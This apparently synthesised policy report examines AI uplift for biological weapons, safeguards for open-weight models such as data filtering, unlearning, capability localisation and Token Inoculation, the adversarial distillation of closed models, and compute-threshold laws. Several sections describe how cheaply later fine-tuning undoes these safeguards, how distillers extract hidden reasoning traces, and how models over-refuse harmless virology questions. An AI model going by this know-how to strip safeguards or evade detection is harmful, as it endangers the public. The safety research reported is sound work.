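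No one has tested what happens when a novice designs an experiment with AI and hands it to someone else to carry out. *From Protocol to Pipette* considers this the next important experiment, because trained staff or an automated laboratory could do the physical work that most participants failed at in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three validation experiments in which instructions written by an AI model successfully ran a laboratory robot. Services that provide such staff or laboratories may have their own checks, so access to one would not necessarily remove every obstacle.

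### Is practical skill still a barrier?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn mostly by doing, such as judging by eye whether an experiment is going well. The 2025 trial supports the view that a lack of this skill stops most novices. Participants had free materials, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, and about 94% of them still failed to complete the core tasks. The trial did not test whether obtaining materials is also a barrier, because the researchers supplied them.

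There are also signs that AI is beginning to supply the skill. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can now give tailored advice over live video and audio. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives other examples, including systems that use smart glasses to guide laboratory workers. It also cites Brent and McKelvey, who argue that the skill barrier was always lower than people thought and that current models can talk a user through a demanding procedure. None of this work demonstrates a complete weapon, and a beginner may be unable to follow even accurate guidance.

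Better information can add to the danger even if skill and materials remain barriers. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attempt succeeds only if someone finds the right information (a 20% chance), has the practical skill (5%) and obtains the materials (10%). If these are independent, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of finding the right information to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.4%, which is still low because of the other barriers but four times higher than before. If a better model also doubled the chance of having enough skill, the overall chance would reach 0.8%.

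The forecasters likewise treated laboratory uplift as relevant to the danger, but not as the only thing that determines it. They estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered twice, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

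The evidence suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a major barrier for novices using mid-2025 models. This is much less certain for the considerably stronger models of late 2026. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of a group using AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their earlier forecasts were too high, but these could be too low, since progress on AI tests has often outpaced forecasts. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further debate about the original.

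### What this means for distilled specialists

A specialist that knows less than its teacher should give no more help than the teacher does. If it is also weaker than the models in the 2025 trial, it would probably not make a large difference to a novice in a laboratory. Participants in that trial could use several leading models at once, without screening classifiers, and most still failed.

This limit has loosened as teachers have improved. By CAISI's estimate, the best open-weight model of June 2026 was more capable overall than the models in the trial. A specialist distilled from it could be weaker than its teacher and still stronger than the models the participants used. Students also sometimes match or beat their teachers on a narrow task, particularly after further training, so each specialist needs to be tested to see whether it is weaker than its teacher.

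A small specialist could also be less useful to a beginner than its test scores suggest. Distilled models can sound as confident as their teacher without being as accurate, and the beginners in these studies were already poor at spotting wrong answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the AI users tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Someone who relied on one small model couldn't make that comparison. A trained person would be better able to catch the model's errors, which is another reason the lack of trials with trained people matters.

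A specialist more clearly changes the conditions of use. It can run privately and offline, and if its safeguards are gone, it will not refuse. Refusals may have made little difference in mid-2025, since 89.6% of the people with AI in that study showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The most cautious closed models now refuse far more, so a model that never refuses offers a greater advantage than it did then. A large open-weight teacher offers the same privacy, but only to people with the hardware to run it.

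No uplift trial measures how much that privacy helps an attacker. Participants have permission to ask questions, so they don't worry that a company will close their account or report them to the police. A real attacker might avoid a closed service because of those risks, even if its model were better.

Whether a model is closed also affects what its developer can do with the results of later trials. METR suggests running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial found a problem, a company with a closed model could tighten its safeguards. METR adds that this approach does not work for releases that nobody can reverse, which include open weights and any specialist already distilled from them.

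## Can safeguards survive release and distillation?

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights before release. So far, keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model during pretraining has withstood later training much better than anything a developer adds afterwards, but someone with modest computing power and suitable data can still overcome it. This method also limits distillation, because a teacher model cannot pass on facts it never learned, although the student model may have learned them elsewhere.

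### What each defence changes

Refusal training changes a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. The developer trains the model to perform worse on hazardous text while preserving its performance on other text. Some methods train the model to predict hazardous text badly, and others push it towards giving every possible next word the same probability. A widely used method called RMU pushes the network's internal activations for hazardous text in a random direction and keeps those for other text where they were.

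Data filtering changes what the model learns. Capability localisation lets the model learn from hazardous text but confines the resulting knowledge to a set of weights that the developer can delete before release.

People can often undo the safeguards that developers add to open models after pretraining, because post-training mostly affects which capabilities a model shows, as Rathi and Radford explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

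### Filtering hazardous biology from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of filtering as a safeguard for open models. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without hazardous biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. The weaker filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Even the most thorough filtering they tried increased the computation required by less than 1%.

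They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test. They found that always choosing the longest option scored 46%, so to reduce such shortcuts they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Blind guessing would score about 25% on the first three rows.

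| Test | No filter | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Corrected for guessing, the scores in the first row mean that the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the questions and the filtered models 12–14%. In the second row, the stronger filter lowered the score to chance. General ability barely changed, but all of these models were weak by current standards.

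The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on hazard-related biology, more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, so a business could adapt such a model to its own documents without accidentally weakening the safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's questions and text collections cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

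### Information supplied to a filtered model

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. This matters because many models can now search the web or a collection of documents.

It may matter less than it first seems, since a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model. But a beginner may also need help applying the document to an experiment that has gone wrong, and a filtered model with strong general reasoning could still give some of that help.

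Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, partly fills this gap. It made the models much worse at using the summaries. It also worked well alongside filtering, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. They also added false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be safer than one that lacked the knowledge. This did not help, and it often raised the models' test scores.

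Filtering training data is less useful against bad behaviour than against knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, models that had seen less abusive text were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no particular knowledge to be abusive, whereas a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact.

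### Larger models and other fields

So far, the evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though larger models learn more from each example and could pick up a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing weapons knowledge. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them.

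The effect of filtering grew with model size under both methods. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained without the medical passages was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For the model filtered by removing whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model's progress in any subject comes mostly from learning how language works generally, which a filter does not prevent, while a larger model has more left to gain from the subject itself.

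Few studies cover more than biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers filtered for all four CBRN fields at once. Their model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the points above the 25% expected from guessing (a fall from 8.7 to 5.8). The drop is small in absolute terms, partly because the model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The score also combines the fields, so it cannot show whether filtering works as well for chemistry or nuclear physics as for biology.

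Other large developers also say they filter their training data, but in August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection these filters give.

### Protein models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological AI tools. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from AISI and several academic partners tested it in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

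The filter made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. As with language models, the effect was stronger in larger models. However, modest further training restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Filtering is durable compared with other safeguards, but the computing power needed to defeat it is cheap, so the remaining protection depends on how hard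 the data are to get.

The study measured how well models predict things about proteins, which is only an indirect measure of their ability to cause harm. The researchers also trained their models for less time than usual, and they expect that longer training would have increased the effect of filtering.

### What filtering costs legitimate biology

Because so much of biology is dual use, every filter removes some useful science. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' checks, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged for removal were hazard-related. Adding the classifier to the final stage of training kept more of the useful text, which slightly raised general scores.

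Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly weakens a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology and hardly affects its prose or programming. Developers can reduce this loss by filtering more finely. When Rathi and Radford hid only the medical passages instead of dropping whole documents, their models lost less biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. A news story about a hospital, for example, could stay in the training data without its clinical details.

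Any filter will remove some useful capability if the hazardous subject is also useful. A protein model that is bad at viral proteins is a worse tool for designing vaccines and antiviral drugs, even if it does well on everything else. The general tests in these studies would not show that loss, because they mostly measure other subjects.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Capability localisation confines hazardous knowledge to part of a model, partly so that the developer can keep a full version as well as a reduced one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves a small share of the network's weights for hazardous material. When the model trains on a document labelled hazardous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on a document labelled safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After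 training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to make the reduced model. One training run thus produces a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as usual. With localisation, unlabelled documents can change any of the weights, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled documents that resemble the hazardous ones tend to change those weights most. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the amount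 missed.

They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the reduced model contained less knowledge of biology than filtered models did. Recovering the biology took seven times as much further training as it did after RMU, and about as much as it did after strict filtering. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computing. With 254 million weights, the model was too small for a meaningful test of weapons-related knowledge.

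Roland and colleagues add a separate module for each subject. The output of a layer is then

output = C(h) + m₁V(h) + m₂N(h) + …

where h is the layer's input, C is the core that every user gets, V and N are the modules for virology and nuclear physics, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects, one run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, at a fifth of the training cost. When half the training data had no labels, the reduced model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. For a filtered model the figure was 85%.

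For an open release, the developer would have to delete the modules, since anyone with the weights could turn on a disabled module. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting them before distribution. They warn that harmful and useful knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly where the two overlap heavily, and they have not tested how post-training affects the separation.

### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

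Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that removing hazardous knowledge is the wrong aim, because a model needs to know a hazardous subject to refuse the right questions about it. Their method, Token Inoculation, inserts a special token before hazardous sentences during an extra round of pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company running the model never supplies the token to the public, so users get the refusal.

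In a model with 14 billion weights, this reduced the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score can fall below chance. The average score on tests of general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals alone reduced the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but the model also refused many harmless questions, which lowered the other average to 47.9%.

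The safeguard still hindered legitimate virology considerably. When the model had to write its own answers, it refused 30% of harmless virology questions, compared with 48% after refusal training alone and none after unlearning. The drawback of unlearning is that the model usually gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers to hazardous questions, about twice the share for Token Inoculation.

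Lee, Han and Yun also varied how many correct hazardous answers the model saw in training. Models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

Rathi and Radford's results cast doubt on part of this argument. After the same refusal training, their model trained without medical passages refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. A model can apparently learn to decline a whole subject because the subject is unfamiliar. However, the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so knowledge of a subject seems to help a model draw the finer distinctions within it that a virologist would want.

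Token Inoculation was designed for closed services, and its developers state that it does not protect against an adversary who holds the weights. Chen and colleagues object to marking in general because the model still learns the harmful knowledge and someone may be able to extract it. An open-weight developer would need to combine it with a method that removes knowledge, which would give up much of Token Inoculation's advantage.

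### Distillation as a defence

Distillation can also keep hazardous knowledge out of the new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by asking why unlearning is so shallow. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. When the researchers later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because the knowledge was still in its weights even though its outputs had stopped showing it.

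A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only outputs. It was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

In practice a developer has no perfectly ignorant model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh one. The teacher's outputs show what it does but little of what it could do after more training, so the student acquires the useful behaviour without the hidden knowledge. In some cases the student was nearly as slow to relearn the subject as a model trained on filtered data. Poor unlearning gave worse results. In arithmetic, for instance, a teacher unlearned with the RMU method could solve only 62% of the addition and subtraction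 problems it was supposed to keep, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the students of better teachers.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

α sets the fraction of each weight that the damage removes, and β sets the strength of the added noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage gives more protection but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

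The evidence is weaker for realistic material. On WMDP's biology and hacking questions, the method made a Google model with 2 billion weights more resistant to relearning, but its general knowledge score fell by almost 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, since it used a tiny fraction of the original model's training data. The method is one of the more practical ideas for open releases because developers who already distil their large models into cheaper ones could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

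### Which defences would limit a student

None of these studies distilled a specialist from a protected open-weight teacher, so the table is an inference from how the defences work.

| Defence in the released teacher | Does the teacher still hold the knowledge? | Would it limit a student? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Only while the teacher refuses |
| Unlearning | Largely, but hidden | Only while it stays hidden |
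| Token Inoculation | Yes | Only while the teacher refuses |
| Data filtering | Only what the filter missed | Yes, unless someone retrains the teacher |
| Localisation, with the parts deleted | Only what leaked into other parts | Yes, unless someone retrains the teacher |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a fresh model | Little, if the unlearning was good | Yes, unless someone retrains the teacher |

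The table covers only what a student could learn from its teacher. Developers of specialists almost always start from a pretrained student, which already has knowledge of its own. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the bilingual model learned to match a teacher that had no Korean almost perfectly, yet kept its own Korean. Distillation therefore works as a defence when a developer distils its own model into a student that starts from scratch, but not when somebody else chooses a student that already has the relevant knowledge.

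In the opposite case, where a filtered student learns from an unfiltered teacher, Tang and Yang's experiments suggest that on-policy distillation would teach the student few of the missing facts. Written answers from the teacher that state those facts would work more like ordinary training data, but nobody has measured how many answers the student would need to learn them. Filtering also had less effect on smaller models, both language and protein, and specialists are usually small. But small models also hold fewer facts, so it is hard to say whether filtering's weaker effect or the models' smaller capacity matters more.

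A student model can also learn general reasoning from a filtered teacher and then work from documents its user supplies. Filtering either model would not prevent this.

A developer's filter limits what its own release adds, but it cannot protect against specialists built entirely from other models. Judging by the test scores of current open-weight models, suitable teacher models for these specialists already exist.

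## Can closed models be kept from being distilled into open ones?

Companies can make their closed models much harder to distil, but they probably can't prevent distillation completely, because anyone who gets answers from a model can train another model on them. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large improvements in their defences. These improvements mainly protect future models, since rivals keep the answers they have already collected.

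### From a closed model to an open one

Developers fear a two-step path. First, a rival company collects a closed model's answers on a large scale, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. Then anyone can distil a small specialist from the published model. The closed model's developer can interfere with the first step by blocking requests and banning accounts, but it has no control over the second.

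When the first step happens without the developer's permission, the industry calls it adversarial distillation. The leading American companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service, because the people collecting the answers want to build a competing product. Academics also distil from commercial models, and Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that most people in the field accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with the original.

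One successful campaign could benefit many companies. The Center for a New American Security points out that once a Chinese developer has built the extracted abilities into its own model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that model.

However, Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation cannot steal a whole model. It lets a company speed up or skip parts of its own training, mostly by supplying good training data. The company still needs a capable base model, skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

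People distilling a closed model meet the same refusals and screening classifiers as anyone else, so they are unlikely to collect many direct answers about weapons. They can still collect harmless-looking scientific answers, and Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on these can increase a student model's hazardous capability.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Suspicions of distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI sent Congress a memo about distillation, and Google described attempts to copy its Gemini models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes that Google named no group.

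The most detailed account came the same month, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Larger accusations followed. The June figure in the table comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the September figure for Alibaba comes from a news report by 93.5 The Lloyd.

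| Disclosed | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
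| September | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot, in part | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek, the best known of the companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, and MiniMax for about four-fifths.

OpenAI's case was much smaller, but it involved an attempt to obtain something more valuable than ordinary answers, the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says nobody broke into a database or gained direct access to users' stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and had reached 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it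 fully stopped the activity. OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related.

Outsiders have little evidence they can use to check these attributions. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February findings, citing technical records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but its post does not include those records. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the story contains no reply, and Anthropic's post includes no response from the three companies it names.

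eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the accusations gained some official support in September, when three US security agencies named six Chinese companies. The agencies may have relied partly on the accusers' data, so their statement may not be independent confirmation. But several companies have described similar activity on their own services, so large-scale adversarial distillation is probably happening, even if a particular attribution is wrong.

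### The targets were not weapons knowledge

The abilities Anthropic listed in February were commercially useful. It said DeepSeek sought reasoning, the grading of other models' answers, and responses to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot sought coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of software tools over many steps. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic did not accuse any of them of seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge.

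Anthropic's September findings were similar. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Syzov, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, counts almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns. It quotes Anthropic's list of targets, which were again tool use, coding, data analysis and reasoning. The contents page of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse and illicit distillation as separate problems.

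Hacking is a partial exception. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, of distilling the hacking capabilities of leading American models. OpenAI also bases much of its safety case for protecting reasoning traces on concerns about hacking.

The concern about CBRN weapons is therefore inferred from two premises. The first is that a model with better general scientific reasoning will also be better at hazardous science, which the Frontier Model Forum raises only as a possibility. The second is that the distilled model will lack the original's safeguards. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, combines them in warning that distilled models could help with weapons development without the constraints that American developers built.

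Better general reasoning plausibly makes a model more capable in hazardous science, but nobody has published a measurement of how much a distillation campaign like these raised a model's hazardous biological capability.

There is better evidence that Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Most of those that SecureBio and Reflection tested refused few high-risk biology requests. However, a company that distills a model can still add its own safeguards before release. In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". In October, it wrote that companies had "in practice" released them without safeguards in proportion to their capability. The later wording is easier to defend because it describes what the companies did rather than an automatic result of distillation.

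### How developers protect closed models

Developers' defences fall into four broad categories. They hide reasoning traces, look for coordinated accounts, verify customers, and share warnings with one another.

Hiding a trace usually means showing the user a summary instead. How much this helps depends on how much better a student model learns from the full trace. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by Xu on a Chinese financial news site, describes a test by Anthropic using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing real software problems. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed about 44% more of the tasks (28.2% against 19.6%), but it still solved most of them. How much of its score came from training on Claude's output depends on how well it could do before training. *OpenAI cuts reasoning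 trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security work.

Distillation is hard to detect because a single request for a worked solution looks like ordinary use, so developers search for patterns across many accounts. Each company sees only part of the traffic, because cloud providers also sell access to the leading models, and privacy promises limit what those providers can share.

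Customer verification makes fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it has tightened its checks on some customer groups elsewhere. Companies also share what they learn with other developers, cloud providers and governments, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI used this channel after the July campaign because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness.

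### How well the defences work

On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new measures had reduced the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Xu adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

On 20 November OpenAI published results from an internal test of attempts to extract hidden reasoning. O'Shei reports that 54.0% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

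These are large improvements, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is an estimate of what happened on its service, where Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers learned to avoid detection, the true reduction would be smaller. OpenAI's figure comes from attacks that OpenAI chose, so it shows that the company has dealt with those attacks and similar ones. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, and OpenAI described the method behind the July campaign as novel.

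Even the small share of data that gets past a developer's defences can be useful. If Anthropic's measures had cut a campaign of 151 million exchanges by 99%, about 1.5 million would have been left. DeepSeek trained its six distilled R1 models on about 800,000 samples, and the s1 model learned from only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The comparison is rough, since many exchanges may contain nothing worth training on and Anthropic's reduction applies specifically to reasoning data. Still, it suggests that defences will do more to stop a company from copying a broad range of abilities than to stop someone who wants a modest amount of data about one subject.

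One company cannot solve the problem alone. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to another developer's less protected model, which would undo much of the benefit. The defences also do not affect existing open-weight models, which anyone can distil without using a closed service.

### How much did distillation help rival models?

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the accused companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, better defences should noticeably slow progress in the best open-weight models. The delay would be shorter if those companies could make most of the same progress without Claude or GPT.

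The Center for a New American Security makes the fullest case that distillation matters. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. The Center says that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude.

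An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's data, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But the shares were far from equal. If the exchanges were similar in length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than its own R1 data, while MiniMax's 13 million would total at least 120 billion. The argument from volume is therefore strong for MiniMax but weak for DeepSeek, at least for the campaigns Anthropic detected.

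The think tank also argues that competitive, well-funded companies would not put so much effort into distillation unless it benefited them. It cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but not that it explains most of their models' ability. A company might use it simply because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write training data.

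Toner is more doubtful. She accepts that Chinese companies are distilling American models and that this helps them, but says public information does not show how much. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress comes only from theft, because their scientists are innovative.

A direct test would require training the same model twice, once with the extracted data and once without. The Center for a New American Security concedes that outsiders have neither the data nor the original model, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because coding is easier to distil or because the companies chose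 to use their limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

Smaller experiments give conflicting hints. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved public models on particular tests, but CTGT's financial student model did just as well when it learned from corrected versions of its own answers, so an improvement after distillation may not come from the teacher. On the present evidence, Toner's position is more convincing. Distillation probably gives these companies a real advantage in the skills they target, but nobody outside them can say how many months behind they would be without it.

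### Who benefits from the defences, and who pays

The companies that warn about distillation also profit from preventing it, since customers must buy from them any ability that rivals cannot copy. Anthropic also uses its findings on distillation to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back the same rivals.

The accusations look selective given the industry's own practices. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, describes distillation as standard practice and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from Lambert's own institute learned from a mix of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began by saying that AI companies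 generally distil. These examples weaken the moral complaint more than the safety argument, because a capable model with weak safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not its developer broke a contract.

Anthropic says its defences have cost it meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers and it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. Giving up those sales shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but its reason may not be safety. It could also sensibly give them up to avoid strengthening a competitor.

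The new restrictions also affect ordinary customers. Xu reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Customers pay for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake, and some developers have had to update their software to work with the restrictions.

O'Shei objects more strongly to the loss of visible reasoning. Customers pay for those tokens, and when a model works on its own for a long time, its reasoning often shows the first sign that it has gone off course. Hiding the reasoning is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices. A summary solves this only if it preserves the warning signs. The developer can still read the full trace, but the customer is usually the one who knows what the model was supposed to be doing.

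Toner adds that a narrow focus on distillation could draw effort away from other threats. For example, none of the defences against distillation would stop someone from stealing a closed model's weights. She favours measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

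## How do laws and policies treat a distilled model?

Most laws on high-risk AI models identify them by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union and California both have such laws in force as of December 2026. A distilled specialist can keep much of its teacher's ability in one field while using a tiny fraction of that computing, so the strictest rules usually don't apply to it. New York passed a similar law with a clause on distillation, but removed the clause before the law took effect. Federal policy in the United States treats distillation mainly as a matter of competition with China.

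### Why compute thresholds miss small specialists

Legislators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A standard estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in its training. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

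Suppose someone distils a large model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, into a small one with 5 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The distillation uses a million written answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²³ |
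| Having the teacher write the answers | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

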